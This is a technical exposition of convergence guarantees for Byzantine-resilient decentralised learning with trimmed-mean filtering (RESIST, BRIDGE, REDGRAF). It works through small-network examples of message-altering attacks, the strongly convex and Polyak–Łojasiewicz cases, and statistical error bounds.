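A complete network needs fewer nodes to tolerate b bad nodes than to tolerate b altered incoming links at each node. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) shows that trimmed averaging on a complete network with up to b bad nodes works when M > 3b, and that no rule of the same memoryless kind works with fewer nodes. Excluding the b bad nodes leaves M − b honest ones, and trimming can remove b honest links at each of them. Two sealed groups again need M − 2b members each, but they can fit among the M − b honest nodes only if M ≤ 3b. With 100 fully connected nodes, the network can tolerate 33 bad nodes or 24 altered incoming links at each node.

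A four-node example with b = 1 shows the gap between the two thresholds. Nodes 1 and 2 hold 0, and nodes 3 and 4 hold 1. In every round the attacker changes node 3's message to nodes 1 and 2 from 1 to 0, and node 1's message to nodes 3 and 4 from 0 to 1, so each node receives exactly one false message.

| Node | Own value | Honest messages | False message | Value kept | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
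| 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nodes 1 and 2 each receive two zeros and a one. They drop one zero and the one, keep the other zero, and stay at 0. Nodes 3 and 4 stay at 1 by the same reasoning. The round changes no node's value, so the attacker can repeat the attack forever on the same links. It sends only values that some honest node holds.

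Gradient steps do not help if each pair's data favour the value it already holds. If nodes 1 and 2 hold 0 and have loss ½w², while nodes 3 and 4 hold 1 and have loss ½(w − 1)², the total loss is smallest at w = 0.5. Each node's gradient is zero at its current model, so both pairs stay 0.5 away from that minimum.

One bad node cannot cause this deadlock. If node 4 is bad, nodes 1 and 2 hold 0, and node 3 holds 1, then node 3 receives two honest zeros and one message from node 4. Whatever node 4 sends, node 3 keeps a zero and moves to 0.5. In the link attack, the attacker could protect both pairs from outside influence because it could falsify messages from two different senders, and it needed a false message at every receiver. By Tseng and Vaidya's condition, four fully connected nodes can still reach agreement if only one link in the network is faulty at a time.

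Adding a fifth node ends the deadlock. Suppose two nodes hold 0, three hold 1, and the attacker again changes one message from the other group at each node to match the receiver's value. Each node at 0 now receives two zeros and two ones, keeps one of each, and moves to ⅓. The nodes at 1 stay there. The gap between the two groups shrinks to ⅔ of its size in every round, so the nodes approach agreement.

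The five nodes approach agreement on 1, although the mean of their starting values was 0.6. Without the attacker, trimming would bring all five to ⅔ after one round. The connectivity condition guarantees that the nodes can agree, but not which value in the honest range they agree on.

### Mixing over changing graphs

In the five-node case the attacker did the same thing every round, but in general the filtered graph may change from round to round, so a proof of agreement has to cover every possible sequence of graphs. Fang and colleagues adapt an argument from Vaidya to do this. Let τ be the number of different filtered graphs. In any τM consecutive rounds, at least one of these graphs must occur at least M times, which gives a source node in that graph enough steps to reach every other node. The rounds in between cannot undo this progress, because each node always keeps some weight on its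 own value.

After τM rounds, every node's value therefore includes a weight of at least β^(τM) on the same node's earlier value. This shared component shrinks the range of values across the network by at least the factor 1 − β^(τM). If Φ(t, t₀) is the product of the mixing matrices from round t₀ to round t, then

|Φ(t, t₀)_ji − c_i| ≤ (1 − β^(τM))^⌊(t − t₀)/(τM)⌋

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. As the rounds continue, every node j gives the same weight c_i to node i's starting value, and the remaining difference falls geometrically. The weights c_i are non-negative and sum to one. They depend on the parameter, the starting round and the attack, and are generally unequal.

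The bound is enough to prove that the nodes agree, but it is too loose to predict how fast. For five fully connected nodes with b = 1, each node can lose two of its four incoming links in six ways, so τ = 6⁵ = 7,776. Fang and colleagues set β to 1/(4b(M − 2b + 1)), which is 1/16 here. The bound therefore guarantees only that the range shrinks by a factor of 1 − 16^(−38,880) every 38,880 rounds, and that factor differs from 1 by about one part in 10^46,816. In the five-node attack above, the gap shrank by a third in one round.

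The J − 1 filtering rounds of trimmed averaging use this mixing to bring the models back together after each gradient step pulls them apart. At the rate in the five-node attack, five rounds would reduce the gap to about 13% of its original size. The proofs need a far larger J than such examples suggest, because they rely on the general bound.

With the trimmed mean, extra rounds also reduce the attacker's influence, whereas without a filter a longer cycle made the damage worse. False values that survive trimming must lie within the current range of honest values, which narrows as the nodes agree. The attacker can still push values towards the same end of that range in every round, so more rounds do not ensure that the nodes settle on the plain average.

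### From Byzantine consensus to RESIST

RESIST combines a filter designed for bad nodes with the gradient steps of decentralised learning. Researchers first analysed the filter for approximate consensus, in which each node holds one number and the honest nodes must nearly agree without leaving the range of their starting values. Vaidya and colleagues took a trimmed-mean algorithm already proved correct on complete networks and established exactly which directed networks allow such agreement. They report that LeBlanc and co-workers independently found conditions for a weaker attacker, whose bad nodes must send the same value to all their neighbours. Tseng and Vaidya later extended the analysis to links that carry altered messages.

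Learning also involves gradients and models with many parameters. Yang and colleagues describe a method in which a server applies the trimmed mean to the workers' gradients and updates one shared model. Without a server, each node must do its own filtering, and it trims whole models rather than gradients. Each node sees a different set of neighbours, so the results can differ from node to node.

ByRDiE, which Yang and Bajwa published in 2019, brought trimmed averaging to decentralised training of models with many parameters. Fang and colleagues describe it as the first method to do this for a general convex loss under attacks on nodes. ByRDiE updates one parameter at a time, so a single pass over a model with d parameters takes d rounds of communication across the network, and every node computes a full gradient in each round.

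BRIDGE (Fang, Yang and Bajwa, 2022) filters all the parameters in one round and then takes one gradient step. *The BRIDGE Framework* (Bajwa, 2024) presents it as a general scheme that can also use other filters, such as the coordinate-wise median. The connectivity condition for the trimmed-mean version, BRIDGE-T, requires graphs from which the bad nodes have been removed to have a source component of at least b + 1 nodes.

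With J = 2, RESIST filters once before each gradient step, and Fang and colleagues identify it with BRIDGE-T run with a fixed step size. Bajwa uses a step size that shrinks over time. In BRIDGE-T and in the equations that Fang and colleagues analyse, a node computes the gradient at the model it held before filtering, but in the RESIST algorithm as written, it uses the filtered model. The match is therefore exact for the analysed equations and only approximate for the written algorithm.

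## Convergence proofs for strongly convex losses

Filtering brings the nodes' models together, but the nodes also need to agree on something close to the ERM solution. Fang and colleagues prove that, for smooth and strongly convex losses, the distance to that solution falls geometrically until it reaches a level determined mainly by how much the nodes' losses differ. The proof covers every attack within the budget, but it requires an enormous J and assumes that the models stay bounded.

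### Strong convexity and smoothness

A differentiable function f is μ-strongly convex and L-smooth if any two models x and y satisfy

(μ/2)‖x − y‖² ≤ f(x) − f(y) − ⟨∇f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ (L/2)‖x − y‖²

The middle expression is the height of f at x above the tangent plane at y. Strong convexity means this height grows at least as fast as a parabola with curvature μ, and smoothness means it grows no faster than one with curvature L. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives this two-sided definition and calls L/μ the condition number. The toy loss ½(w − a)² has μ = L = 1, so its condition number is 1, while a loss shaped like a long, narrow valley has a much larger one.

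A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimiser, and the size of its gradient is at least μ times the distance from that minimiser. A persistent error of size e in the gradient can therefore hold the model at most e/μ away from the minimiser. Smoothness limits the effect of disagreement, because two models a distance δ apart have gradients that differ by at most Lδ. If a loss has both properties and the step size h is below 2/(μ + L), each exact gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimiser by at most 1 − μh.

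Fang and colleagues require every node's loss to have both properties. Adding a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖², as ridge regression does, makes a convex loss strongly convex but also moves the solution slightly.

### Following a weighted mean

Let s count RESIST cycles, and let the vector w_k(s) list every node's value of parameter k at the start of cycle s. The J − 1 filtering matrices of that cycle multiply to a single row-stochastic matrix Q_k(s), so one cycle is

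w_k(s+1) = Q_k(s) w_k(s) − h g_k(s)

where g_k(s) lists the matching entries of the nodes' gradients.

For DGD with a doubly stochastic matrix, a proof can follow the plain mean of the models, which averaging does not change. Filtering does change the plain mean, so Fang and colleagues follow a weighted mean instead. Imagine that the nodes took no more gradient steps from cycle s onwards and only applied the remaining filtering matrices. They would agree on some weighted average of their current values, and c_k(s) is the list of weights in that average. It follows that

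c_k(s)ᵀ = c_k(s+1)ᵀ Q_k(s)

Filtering does not change the weighted mean, provided the mean after filtering is calculated with the next cycle's weights. These weights are used only in the proof, since no node could calculate them without knowing about attacks that have not happened yet.

Write ŵ(s) for the model made up of these weighted means, one for each parameter. Only the gradients can move it:

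ŵ_k(s+1) = ŵ_k(s) − h Σ_j c_kj(s+1) ∇_k f_j(w_j(s))

Ordinary gradient descent on the ERM objective f, the plain average of the f_j, would subtract h∇_k f(ŵ(s)) instead. The two steps differ because each node evaluates its gradient at its own model rather than at ŵ, and because the weights c_kj are unequal. Separating these causes gives

ŵ(s+1) = ŵ(s) − h∇f(ŵ(s)) + e_1(s) + e_2(s)

The error from disagreement, e_2, is at most Lh√(Md) times the total disagreement over all parameters. The error from wrong weights, e_1, has the entry

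h [∇_k f(ŵ(s)) − Σ_j c_kj(s+1) ∇_k f_j(ŵ(s))]

for parameter k. More filtering rounds reduce e_2 but not necessarily e_1, since the nodes can agree perfectly while giving one node's data too little influence.

Gaucher and colleagues use the same strategy for attacks on nodes in a system with a server. They treat the output of a robust filter as the true gradient plus a bounded error, and apply existing results on gradient descent with inexact gradients. All their clients evaluate gradients at the server's model, so there is no disagreement between models. Without a server, the proof has to control the gradient error and the disagreement at once.

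### Two errors that feed each other

By Lemma 4.7 of Fang and colleagues, the disagreement after a cycle is at most a_1 times the disagreement before it, plus h(√M + 1) times the spread of the nodes' gradients, where

a_1 = M^(3/2) (√M + 1) (1 − β^(τM))^⌊(J − 2)/(τM)⌋

The last factor is the mixing bound from the consensus analysis. The factors in front of it come from converting between matrix norms. For M = 5, these factors multiply to about 36, so the filtering rounds must reduce differences more than 36-fold before this inequality guarantees any progress.

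The spread of the gradients depends on the current disagreement, on the distance of ŵ from the ERM solution w*, and on

Δ = Σ_j ‖w* − w_j*‖

where w_j* is the model that minimises node j's own loss. The errors therefore feed each other. Disagreement pushes ŵ off course, and a ŵ far from w* means larger gradients, which pull the nodes further apart.

To handle this loop, the proof stacks the errors in a vector g(s). For each parameter it contains the nodes' disagreement with the plain mean and with the weighted mean, and its final entry is the distance from ŵ to w*. The vector satisfies

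g(s+1) ≤ A(h, J) g(s) + ε(s)

where ε(s) collects the terms that come from differences between the losses. If h were zero, A would be diagonal, with entries below 1 for the disagreements (given a large enough J) and exactly 1 for the distance. A small positive h lowers that last entry to 1 − μh and adds small terms off the diagonal. The largest eigenvalue of A in absolute value is then at most 1 − (μ − ε)h for some small ε, so repeated multiplication by A shrinks the errors geometrically.

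### The guarantee

Theorem 5.5 applies if the network meets the connectivity condition, every loss is smooth and strongly convex, the models stay in a bounded region, J exceeds a threshold and h is sufficiently small. After S cycles, up to a constant factor,

‖g(S)‖ ≤ (1 − (μ − ε)h)^S ‖g(0)‖ + (C_0 + Δ)/(μ − ε)

The new quantity is

C_0 = sup_s Σ_k |∇_k f(ŵ(s)) − Σ_j c_kj(s+1) ∇_k f_j(ŵ(s))|

C_0 is the largest gradient error that the unequal weights cause at any point in the run. It measures the combined harm from the filter and the attacker, while Δ depends only on the data.

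The theorem's second part is more informative, because it bounds the errors separately. The disagreement falls geometrically to a level proportional to h. The weighted mean approaches w* geometrically until

‖ŵ(S) − w*‖ ≤ C_0/μ + (a term proportional to h)

A smaller step size therefore brings the nodes closer to one another but does not remove C_0/μ. It also slows training, because each cycle removes only about a fraction μh of the remaining error.

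Theorem 5.8 restates the result in time slots, so the exponent S becomes roughly t/J, where t is the number of slots. If μ = 1 and h = 0.1, the part of the error that can shrink halves in about seven cycles. With J = 6, that takes 42 slots, 35 of them for communication.

Corollary 5.10 bounds the leftover error by the largest difference between any two nodes' gradients:

C_0 + Δ ≤ (2d(M − 1) + M/μ) × max ‖∇f_i − ∇f_j‖

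The maximum runs over all pairs of nodes and over a ball that contains the weighted means and all the minimisers. The factor in front grows with the number of parameters d and the number of nodes M, so for large models the bound is useful only if the gradients are extremely similar.

If all the local losses are identical, so are their gradients, and any weighted average of the gradients equals their plain average. The filter's choice of weights therefore doesn't matter, and C_0 = Δ = 0. RESIST then converges exactly to w* with a fixed step size, whatever the attacker does within its budget. However, each node could also find w* without cooperating. The guarantee is more useful in practice when the losses are close but not equal, as when all the nodes draw their data from one source.

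### An honest outlier

The leftover error can be large even without an attack. In the earlier example of five fully connected nodes with a = (0, 0, 0, 0, 10) and b = 1, trimming alone holds four nodes at 0, although the ERM solution is 2.

The fifth node receives four zeros, so every filtering round divides its value by 3, and its gradient step then pulls it towards 10. Just after that step it settles at

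10h / (1 − (1 − h)/3^(J−1))

which gives the earlier 1.43 for h = 0.1 and J = 2. With J = 6 it is about 1.00, and with h = 0.01 and J = 2 it is 0.15. As h shrinks, all five nodes agree on 0, and the average loss there is 10, compared with 8 at the ERM solution.

These numbers match the theorem's separate bounds. The disagreement vanishes in proportion to h, but the bias does not. The fifth node's weight in ŵ is zero, so the weighted gradient is ŵ − 0, while the ERM gradient is ŵ − 2. Their difference is always 2, so C_0/μ = 2, which is exactly the distance between the nodes' answer and the right one.

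The combined bound is much looser. Here Δ = 4 × 2 + 8 = 16, so C_0 + Δ is 18, and Corollary 5.10 bounds it by 13 × 10 = 130. The first part of Theorem 5.8 then multiplies C_0 + Δ by √(3d)(√M + 1)M, which is about 28. This gives a bound of at least 500 on the combined error, whose true value approaches 4.5 as h shrinks. A simple argument gives a better bound. With h at most 1, each gradient step moves a model part of the way towards its own a_j, and filtering keeps it among the honest values, so models that start between 0 and 10 stay there and are never more than 8 from the solution.

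Filtering causes this bias, which grows with the outlier. If the fifth node's readings averaged 1,000, the ERM solution would be 200, but the network would still settle at 0. In the original example, where the ERM solution is 2, no attack within the budget can cause a larger error than settling at 0. An attacker could raise the fifth node's weight to at most ⅓ by sending very large values. The nodes would then agree on about 3.33, which is closer to 2 than 0 is. Any method that tolerates such attacks must have some bias of this kind.

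### The number of filtering rounds

Theorem 5.5 requires

J > τM log(2M^(3/2)(√M + 1)) / log(1/(1 − β^(τM))) + τM + 2

which guarantees that a_1 is below ½. For five fully connected nodes with b = 1, the mixing bound had τM = 38,880 and β = 1/16. Then:

- β^(τM) = 16^(−38,880), which is 1 divided by about 1.5 × 10^46,816.
- For a number x this small, log(1/(1 − x)) is practically equal to x, so dividing by it multiplies by 1.5 × 10^46,816.
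- The logarithm in the numerator is log 72.4, or about 4.28.

The product 38,880 × 4.28 × 1.5 × 10^46,816 is about 2.5 × 10^46,821, and the remaining terms are negligible. No computer could finish a single cycle of that length, so even on five nodes the theorem guarantees nothing for any usable J. Fang and colleagues call the bound conservative, recommend tuning J by experiment, and used values from 2 to 51 in their simulations.

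The number is so large because the mixing bound counts only one node's guaranteed influence on the others after τM rounds and assumes that this influence shrinks to 1/16 of its size each round. A real filtering round mixes information along many links at once.

The calculation is much easier without an attacker. Nedich (2026) shows in workshop slides that honest nodes with a fixed mixing matrix on a strongly connected network reach a weighted consensus geometrically, at a rate set by the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue. In the earlier two-node network with uneven weights, this eigenvalue is ¼, which matches the drop in the gap between the nodes from 2 to 0.5 after one round of averaging. This method does not work for RESIST because the matrices change between rounds. Fang and colleagues point out that matrices with different eigenvectors cannot share one convenient measure of size, so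 small eigenvalues in each matrix do not guarantee that their product shrinks.

A sharper analysis would have to follow the spread of the values themselves rather than a guaranteed minimum weight. On a complete network this takes only a few lines. In each filtering round a node averages M − 2b values, its own and those that survive trimming. To push this average up as far as possible, the attacker replaces the b smallest messages with huge ones. The filter drops the huge values along with the b smallest messages that remain, so the result is at most the average of the M − 2b largest honest values in the network. By the same argument, it is at least the average of the M − 2b smallest. If M > 4b, these two groups have M − 4b values in common, which cancel when we subtract one average from the other. This leaves

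new range ≤ 2b/(M − 2b) × old range

for any attack within the budget. With M = 5 and b = 1 the factor is ⅔, which is exactly what the attack on five nodes in the previous section achieved. At M = 4b the factor is 1, so the spread need not shrink, as the four-node deadlock showed.

If this rate replaced the general one in the theorem and the other constants stayed the same, eleven filtering rounds would be enough for five nodes, so J = 12. For 100 fully connected nodes with b = 10, the factor is ¼ and J = 9 would be enough. Sparse networks are harder because neighbours see different sets of values, and the two averages may no longer overlap. A useful theorem for sparse networks would need a mixing rate that depends on how well connected the network is rather than on how many filtered graphs it has.

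### Why the models are assumed to stay bounded

C_0 is a supremum over the whole run. If the models could drift without limit, the differences between the nodes' gradients might also grow without limit, making the bound infinite. Fang and colleagues therefore assume that every node's models stay within some bounded region, which may depend on the starting point.

They acknowledge that trimming does not guarantee this assumption. It prevents an arbitrarily large false value from entering the average directly, but it does not bound the whole run, since the nodes also take gradient steps. They note that similar assumptions are common in decentralised optimisation, and they construct a restricted case to show that theirs can hold. They also consider projecting each model back into a fixed region after every gradient step. That would enforce the bound, but their theorems do not cover the modified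 algorithm because projection and filtering need not commute.

In the outlier example, boundedness followed from a simple argument about one parameter. With two parameters it can fail. Take ten fully connected nodes and b = 2, which satisfies M > 4b. Write a model as (x, y), and let

- nodes 1 to 5 have the loss ½(x² + 2.8xy + 2y²);
- nodes 6 to 10 have the loss ½(2x² + 2.8xy + y²).

Both losses are strongly convex with their minimum at (0, 0), so w* = (0, 0) and Δ = 0. Every node starts at (1, −1).

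In each round the attacker replaces two of the messages that each node receives, one from each group. Each false message contains an x larger than any honest x and a y more negative than any honest y. The filter discards these false values, but it also discards the two smallest honest values of x and the two largest honest values of y.

1. Before a gradient step, all the nodes agree on (r, −r), with r = 1 at the start.
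2. After the step, the first group holds x = (1 + 0.4h)r and the second group holds x = (1 − 0.6h)r.
3. In the next filtering round, trimming removes two of the smaller values at every node. What is left, including the node's own value, is four copies of the larger x and two of the smaller.
4. Every node's new x is therefore (1 + h/15)r. For y the groups swap roles, and every node's new y is −(1 + h/15)r.

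The models' distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1 + h/15 each cycle. With h = 0.1, it is about 770 times larger after 1,000 cycles. A smaller step size only slows the growth. A larger J does not help, because all the nodes already agree after one filtering round. Without the attacker, trimming would keep three copies of each value, and r would be multiplied by 1 − 0.1h each cycle.

This happens because the filter uses different weights for different parameters, giving the first group ⅔ of the weight for x but only ⅓ for y. The combined step is the same as gradient descent on ⅔x² + 1.4xy + ⅔y². This function decreases without bound along the line y = −x, even though each node's own loss has a minimum.

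The example is consistent with Theorem 5.5, which assumes bounded models. It shows that the theorem's other conditions do not guarantee boundedness, and that an attacker can make the models unbounded even while the filter discards every false value. Projection would stop the models at the edge of the permitted region, but they could still be far from the solution, and C_0 would grow with the size of the region.

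The danger arises when the losses differ in curvature, because the differences between their gradients then grow with distance from the solution. If these differences are bounded everywhere by a constant, as with the toy losses, then C_0 is finite by the argument of Corollary 5.10, without any assumption about the models. If the losses are identical, C_0 is zero, and it follows directly from the error recursion that the models stay bounded.

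### REDGRAF and attacks on nodes

The closest earlier guarantee is for REDGRAF, a 2025 framework by Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram for resisting attacks on nodes. One of its methods applies the coordinate-wise trimmed mean once before each gradient step, with a fixed step size, so it has the same update structure as RESIST with J = 2. Fang and colleagues report that REDGRAF's analysis also proves geometric convergence to a neighbourhood for strongly convex losses. The neighbourhood's radius is proportional to the spread of the minimisers of the honest nodes' local losses, measured by the smallest ball that encloses them.

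This radius is zero if all the honest minimisers coincide, even when the losses have different shapes. RESIST's bound is zero only under the stricter condition that the nodes' gradients match throughout the relevant region. But REDGRAF's theorem for the trimmed mean applies only to sufficiently well-conditioned losses. According to Fang and colleagues, the condition number must effectively be close to 1 for models with many parameters, which they call highly restrictive.

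A rough calculation shows how such a requirement can arise. Suppose every honest model is within distance R of a common minimiser. Trimming then ensures only that each parameter is within R of its correct value, which allows the whole model to be as far as √d R away. The best fixed step size shrinks this distance by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the condition number. A proof based on these two facts needs

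√d (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) < 1

With 100 parameters, κ must be below 1.22, and with 10,000 parameters below 1.02. Practical losses are rarely so well conditioned.

Some restriction is necessary, though, because the two-parameter example also works with bad nodes. Suppose two bad nodes join the ten honest ones and send everyone a very large x and a very negative y. The honest nodes receive their neighbours' true messages and discard the false ones. Each then averages five copies of the larger x and three of the smaller, so r grows by a factor of 1 + h/40 per cycle. The models diverge even though the honest nodes' losses all have the same minimiser. Each loss has a condition number of about 220.

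Gaucher and colleagues handle the same difficulty with an explicit condition. They assume that the mean squared distance between the honest gradients and their average ∇f is at most G² + B²‖∇f‖². Here G measures differences that persist at the solution, and B measures differences that grow along with the gradient. They also give each filter a coefficient ν, which limits its squared error to ν times the variance of the honest inputs. For step sizes of at most 1/L, the excess loss then falls geometrically to at most

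νG² / (μ(1 − νB²))

provided that νB² < 1. This condition ensures that the filter's error stays smaller than the gradient when the model is far from the solution. In the example with bad nodes G is zero, but B² is at least 25, so ν would have to be below 0.04. The coefficient that Gaucher and colleagues list for the trimmed mean is 3.75 with two bad nodes among twelve. Their theorem therefore makes no promise in a case where training does in fact diverge.

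A network's owners could in principle check restrictions on conditioning or on B before training, because these concern the losses. They cannot check RESIST's boundedness assumption in advance, since it depends on how the run goes, including what the attacker does. However, RESIST's theorem allows any condition number and covers attacks that move between links.

REDGRAF also includes the method SDMMFD, which applies three filters in each iteration. Fang and colleagues note that each node therefore needs three times as many neighbours to withstand a given number of attacks, so on a fixed network SDMMFD tolerates only a third as many attacks as RESIST. The radius in SDMMFD's guarantee also grows with √d.

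## Convergence proofs for nonconvex losses and finite data

The guarantees so far require every node's loss to be strongly convex, which excludes neural networks and even some linear models. Fang and colleagues prove weaker guarantees for two broader classes of loss. They then extend the results from the training data to unseen data, assuming all nodes sample from the same population.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

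Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its predictions depend only on their sum. Its loss might be f(x, y) = ½(x + y − 1)². Every point on the line x + y = 1 has zero loss. Since the loss is flat along this line, it is not strongly convex. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026) points out that strong convexity can fail even for linear regression with a squared error.

Gradient descent still converges geometrically in this example. If r = x + y − 1, the gradient is (r, r), and each step multiplies r by 1 − 2h. What makes this work is that the gradient is large whenever the loss is far above its minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition expresses this property as

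f(w) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖² / (2μ)

where f* is the lowest value of f and μ is a positive constant. In the example, f − f* = ½r² and ‖∇f‖² = 2r², so the condition holds with μ = 2.

Polyak proposed the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition in 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, show that it is weaker than the main alternatives to strong convexity studied over the previous 25 years. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves that every μ-strongly convex loss satisfies the condition with the same μ.

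The geometric rate takes two steps to derive. If f is L-smooth, one gradient step gives

f(w − h∇f(w)) ≤ f(w) − ½h(2 − Lh)‖∇f(w)‖²

The PŁ condition guarantees that ‖∇f(w)‖² is at least 2μ(f(w) − f*). Each step therefore multiplies the gap f − f* by at most 1 − μh(2 − Lh), which is below 1 for any step size h under 2/L. This bound does not require convexity. Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022) prove in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* that, for smooth losses, gradient descent with a fixed step size approaches the optimal value geometrically only if the PŁ condition holds.

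Under the PŁ condition, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum, so there are no saddle points or poor local minima. But there may be many global minima. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the extreme example of a constant function, which satisfies the condition trivially.

The loss ½(y − sin x)² satisfies the condition with μ = 1, although it is not convex. Its minimisers lie on the curve y = sin x. The models (0, 0) and (π, 0) both have zero loss, but their average, (π/2, 0), has a loss of ½. Averaging good models can therefore produce a bad one, which cannot happen with a convex loss.

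### Geometric convergence of the loss

Fang and colleagues require the PŁ condition only for f, the average of the nodes' losses. Checking each node's loss separately would not be enough. In their example, ½(y − sin x)² and ¼(y − 3 − sin(x − 3))² both satisfy the condition, but their sum has saddle points. Setting the gradient of the sum to zero shows that one saddle lies near (4.64, 0.67), where the sum is about 4.16, compared with about 0.17 at its minimum.

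Theorem 6.4 keeps the earlier assumptions about connectivity, J and bounded models. For any step size below 2/L, the weighted mean ŵ after S cycles satisfies

f(ŵ(S)) − f* ≤ (1 − μh(2 − Lh))^S (f(ŵ(0)) − f*) + LDC_0/(μ(2 − Lh)) + (a term proportional to h)

Here D is the diameter of a region that contains the models and at least one minimiser of each loss, and C_0 is again the largest gradient error due to unequal weights. The loss therefore falls geometrically to within O(C_0 + h) of its minimum. The nodes' disagreement still falls to a level proportional to h, because that part of the proof doesn't use convexity.

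The theorem bounds the loss at ŵ but not the distance from ŵ to any particular minimiser. If the minimisers form a long valley, two runs could reach equally low losses at opposite ends of it.

The C_0 term is larger than it needs to be. For a step size of at most 1/L, a gradient step with an error e in the gradient satisfies

f(new) ≤ f(old) − ½h‖∇f(old)‖² + ½h‖e‖²

With the PŁ condition, this means the gap settles at no more than ‖e‖²/(2μ), which approaches C_0²/(2μ) or less as h shrinks. In the earlier outlier example, C_0 was 2 and the network settled at a loss 2 above the minimum. The sharper bound is also exactly 2, while the corresponding term in Theorem 6.4 approaches 10 when D = 10.

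### Smooth losses without the PŁ condition

Neural networks need not satisfy the PŁ condition. For general smooth losses, Fang and colleagues bound the size of the gradient instead of the loss. Theorem 6.6 uses step sizes that shrink as

h(s) = p/(s + 1)^(½+ε), with 0 < ε < ½ and 0 < p ≤ 1/(2L)

After S cycles,

min ‖∇f(ŵ(s))‖² ≤ C/S^(½−ε) + 2LDC_0

where the minimum is over the cycles so far and C does not depend on S. The step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so the models can still travel as far as they need to. They also shrink fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, which limits the accumulated error. The nodes' disagreement vanishes at the rate 1/S^(½+ε).

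Shrinking step sizes gave a link attacker complete control of plain DGD, but trimming prevents this. The C_0 term remains, however long training lasts.

The rate is slow. With ε = 0.1, reducing the first term tenfold takes about 316 times as many cycles. Fang and colleagues note that this rate matches the best-known rate for centralised stochastic gradient descent with the same step sizes. Gradient descent with exact gradients has a faster rate of 1/S, which follows from setting e = 0 in the inequality above and summing over S steps of fixed size.

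Theorem 6.7 covers a run whose length S is fixed in advance, with a constant step size of 1/√S. It bounds the average squared gradient over the run by a term proportional to 1/√S plus roughly LDC_0. A bound on the average is more useful than one on the minimum because finding the cycle with the smallest gradient would require every node's data, whereas stopping at a random cycle gives an expected squared gradient equal to the average.

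But the theorem requires S to exceed L⁶(MdD)⁴. For 50 nodes and a model of only 1,000 parameters, with L = D = 1, this is 6.25 × 10¹⁸ cycles, which, like the required J, is far beyond any real training run.

### Small gradients and saddle points

A small gradient does not guarantee a good model. At the saddle near (4.64, 0.67), the loss is about 25 times its minimum, but the gradient is zero, so gradient descent that started exactly there would never move. The gradient is also zero at a poor local minimum. The theorems for general smooth losses rule out neither outcome, and Fang and colleagues leave escaping saddle points to future work.

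An attacker could make it harder for nodes to escape a saddle. For example, five fully connected nodes with b = 1 might be near a saddle where, in one direction, x, node j's loss is −½x² + a_j x, with the a_j equal to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The a_j cancel in the average loss, whose gradient is −x. Without an attack, x grows by a factor of 1 + h per cycle, so the nodes move away from the saddle.

After each gradient step from a common point, the five models are spaced h apart. If the attacker replaces high values with very low ones, the filter drops these false values and the highest remaining honest ones. After enough filtering rounds, the nodes nearly agree on the average of the three lowest models, which is h below the mean of all five. At x = 1, this shift cancels the outward movement of hx. By pulling less hard, or in the other direction, the attacker can hold the models anywhere between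 about −1 and 1, although the loss would keep falling if they moved further out.

### From training data to unseen data

The results so far concern the average loss on a fixed set of training data. To cover unseen data, Fang and colleagues assume that each node draws N independent samples from the same population. Every local loss f_j then estimates the same statistical risk R. As N grows, all the local gradients approach ∇R, so the weights the filter gives them matter less and C_0 shrinks.

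A simple calculation shows how the weights affect the rate. Suppose each node's estimate of one entry of the gradient has a random error with variance σ²/N. If the errors are independent and the weights c_j are fixed, the weighted average has variance

(σ²/N) Σ_j c_j² = σ²‖c‖²/N

Its typical error is therefore σ‖c‖/√N. We can think of 1/‖c‖² as the effective number of cooperating nodes, which ranges from 1 when one node has all the weight to M when all M nodes have equal weight. The weights of ⅓ and ⅔ in the earlier two-node network give 1.8.

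The statistical error terms in Theorems 8.2 to 8.5 have the same form, ‖α‖/√N, where ‖α‖² lies between 1/M and 1. To see the size of this range, divide 60,000 samples equally among 50 nodes, so that N = 1,200:

| Effective number of nodes | Scale of the statistical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/√1,200 ≈ 0.029 |
| 10 | 1/√12,000 ≈ 0.0091 |
| 50 | 1/√60,000 ≈ 0.0041 |

The best case is about seven times better than the worst. A node training alone would need 50 times as much data to match the best case.

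### The worst-case weights

In a real run the weights depend on the models, which depend on the data, and an attacker could favour nodes whose random errors point the same way. The proof therefore bounds the error for all possible weights and all models in the region at once. It covers both sets with increasingly fine grids of points and adds up the probabilities that the bound fails.

The vector α is accordingly a worst case. It is the longest weight vector that any attack within the budget could produce on the given network, so it does not describe a particular attack. With probability at least 1 − η,

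C_0 ≤ 24d‖α‖(L' + 2LD)√((M + d + log(2d/η))/N)

where L'/2 is the largest possible size of the loss, or of any entry of its gradient, on a single sample.

This bound shows how the error scales, but it can be far too large to estimate the error. For example, a linear classifier that sorts images of 784 pixels into ten classes has 7,840 parameters. With the 50 nodes above, L = L' = D = 1, η = 0.05 and equal weights, the bound on C_0 is about 205,000, although the limit on the size of the gradients already implies that C_0 is at most 7,840.

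The M under the square root also makes the bound improve less as nodes are added. If M is much larger than d, it cancels the benefit of ‖α‖ being as small as 1/√M. The explicit bound shows the full gain from cooperation only when the model has many more parameters than the network has nodes.

Fang and colleagues state that they cannot determine α exactly, only that ‖α‖² lies between 1/M and 1. The theory therefore does not give the value of ‖α‖² for a particular attack. When ‖α‖² = 1, the guaranteed rate is the same as for a node training alone, so the theorems do not guarantee that cooperation under attack reduces the statistical error at all.

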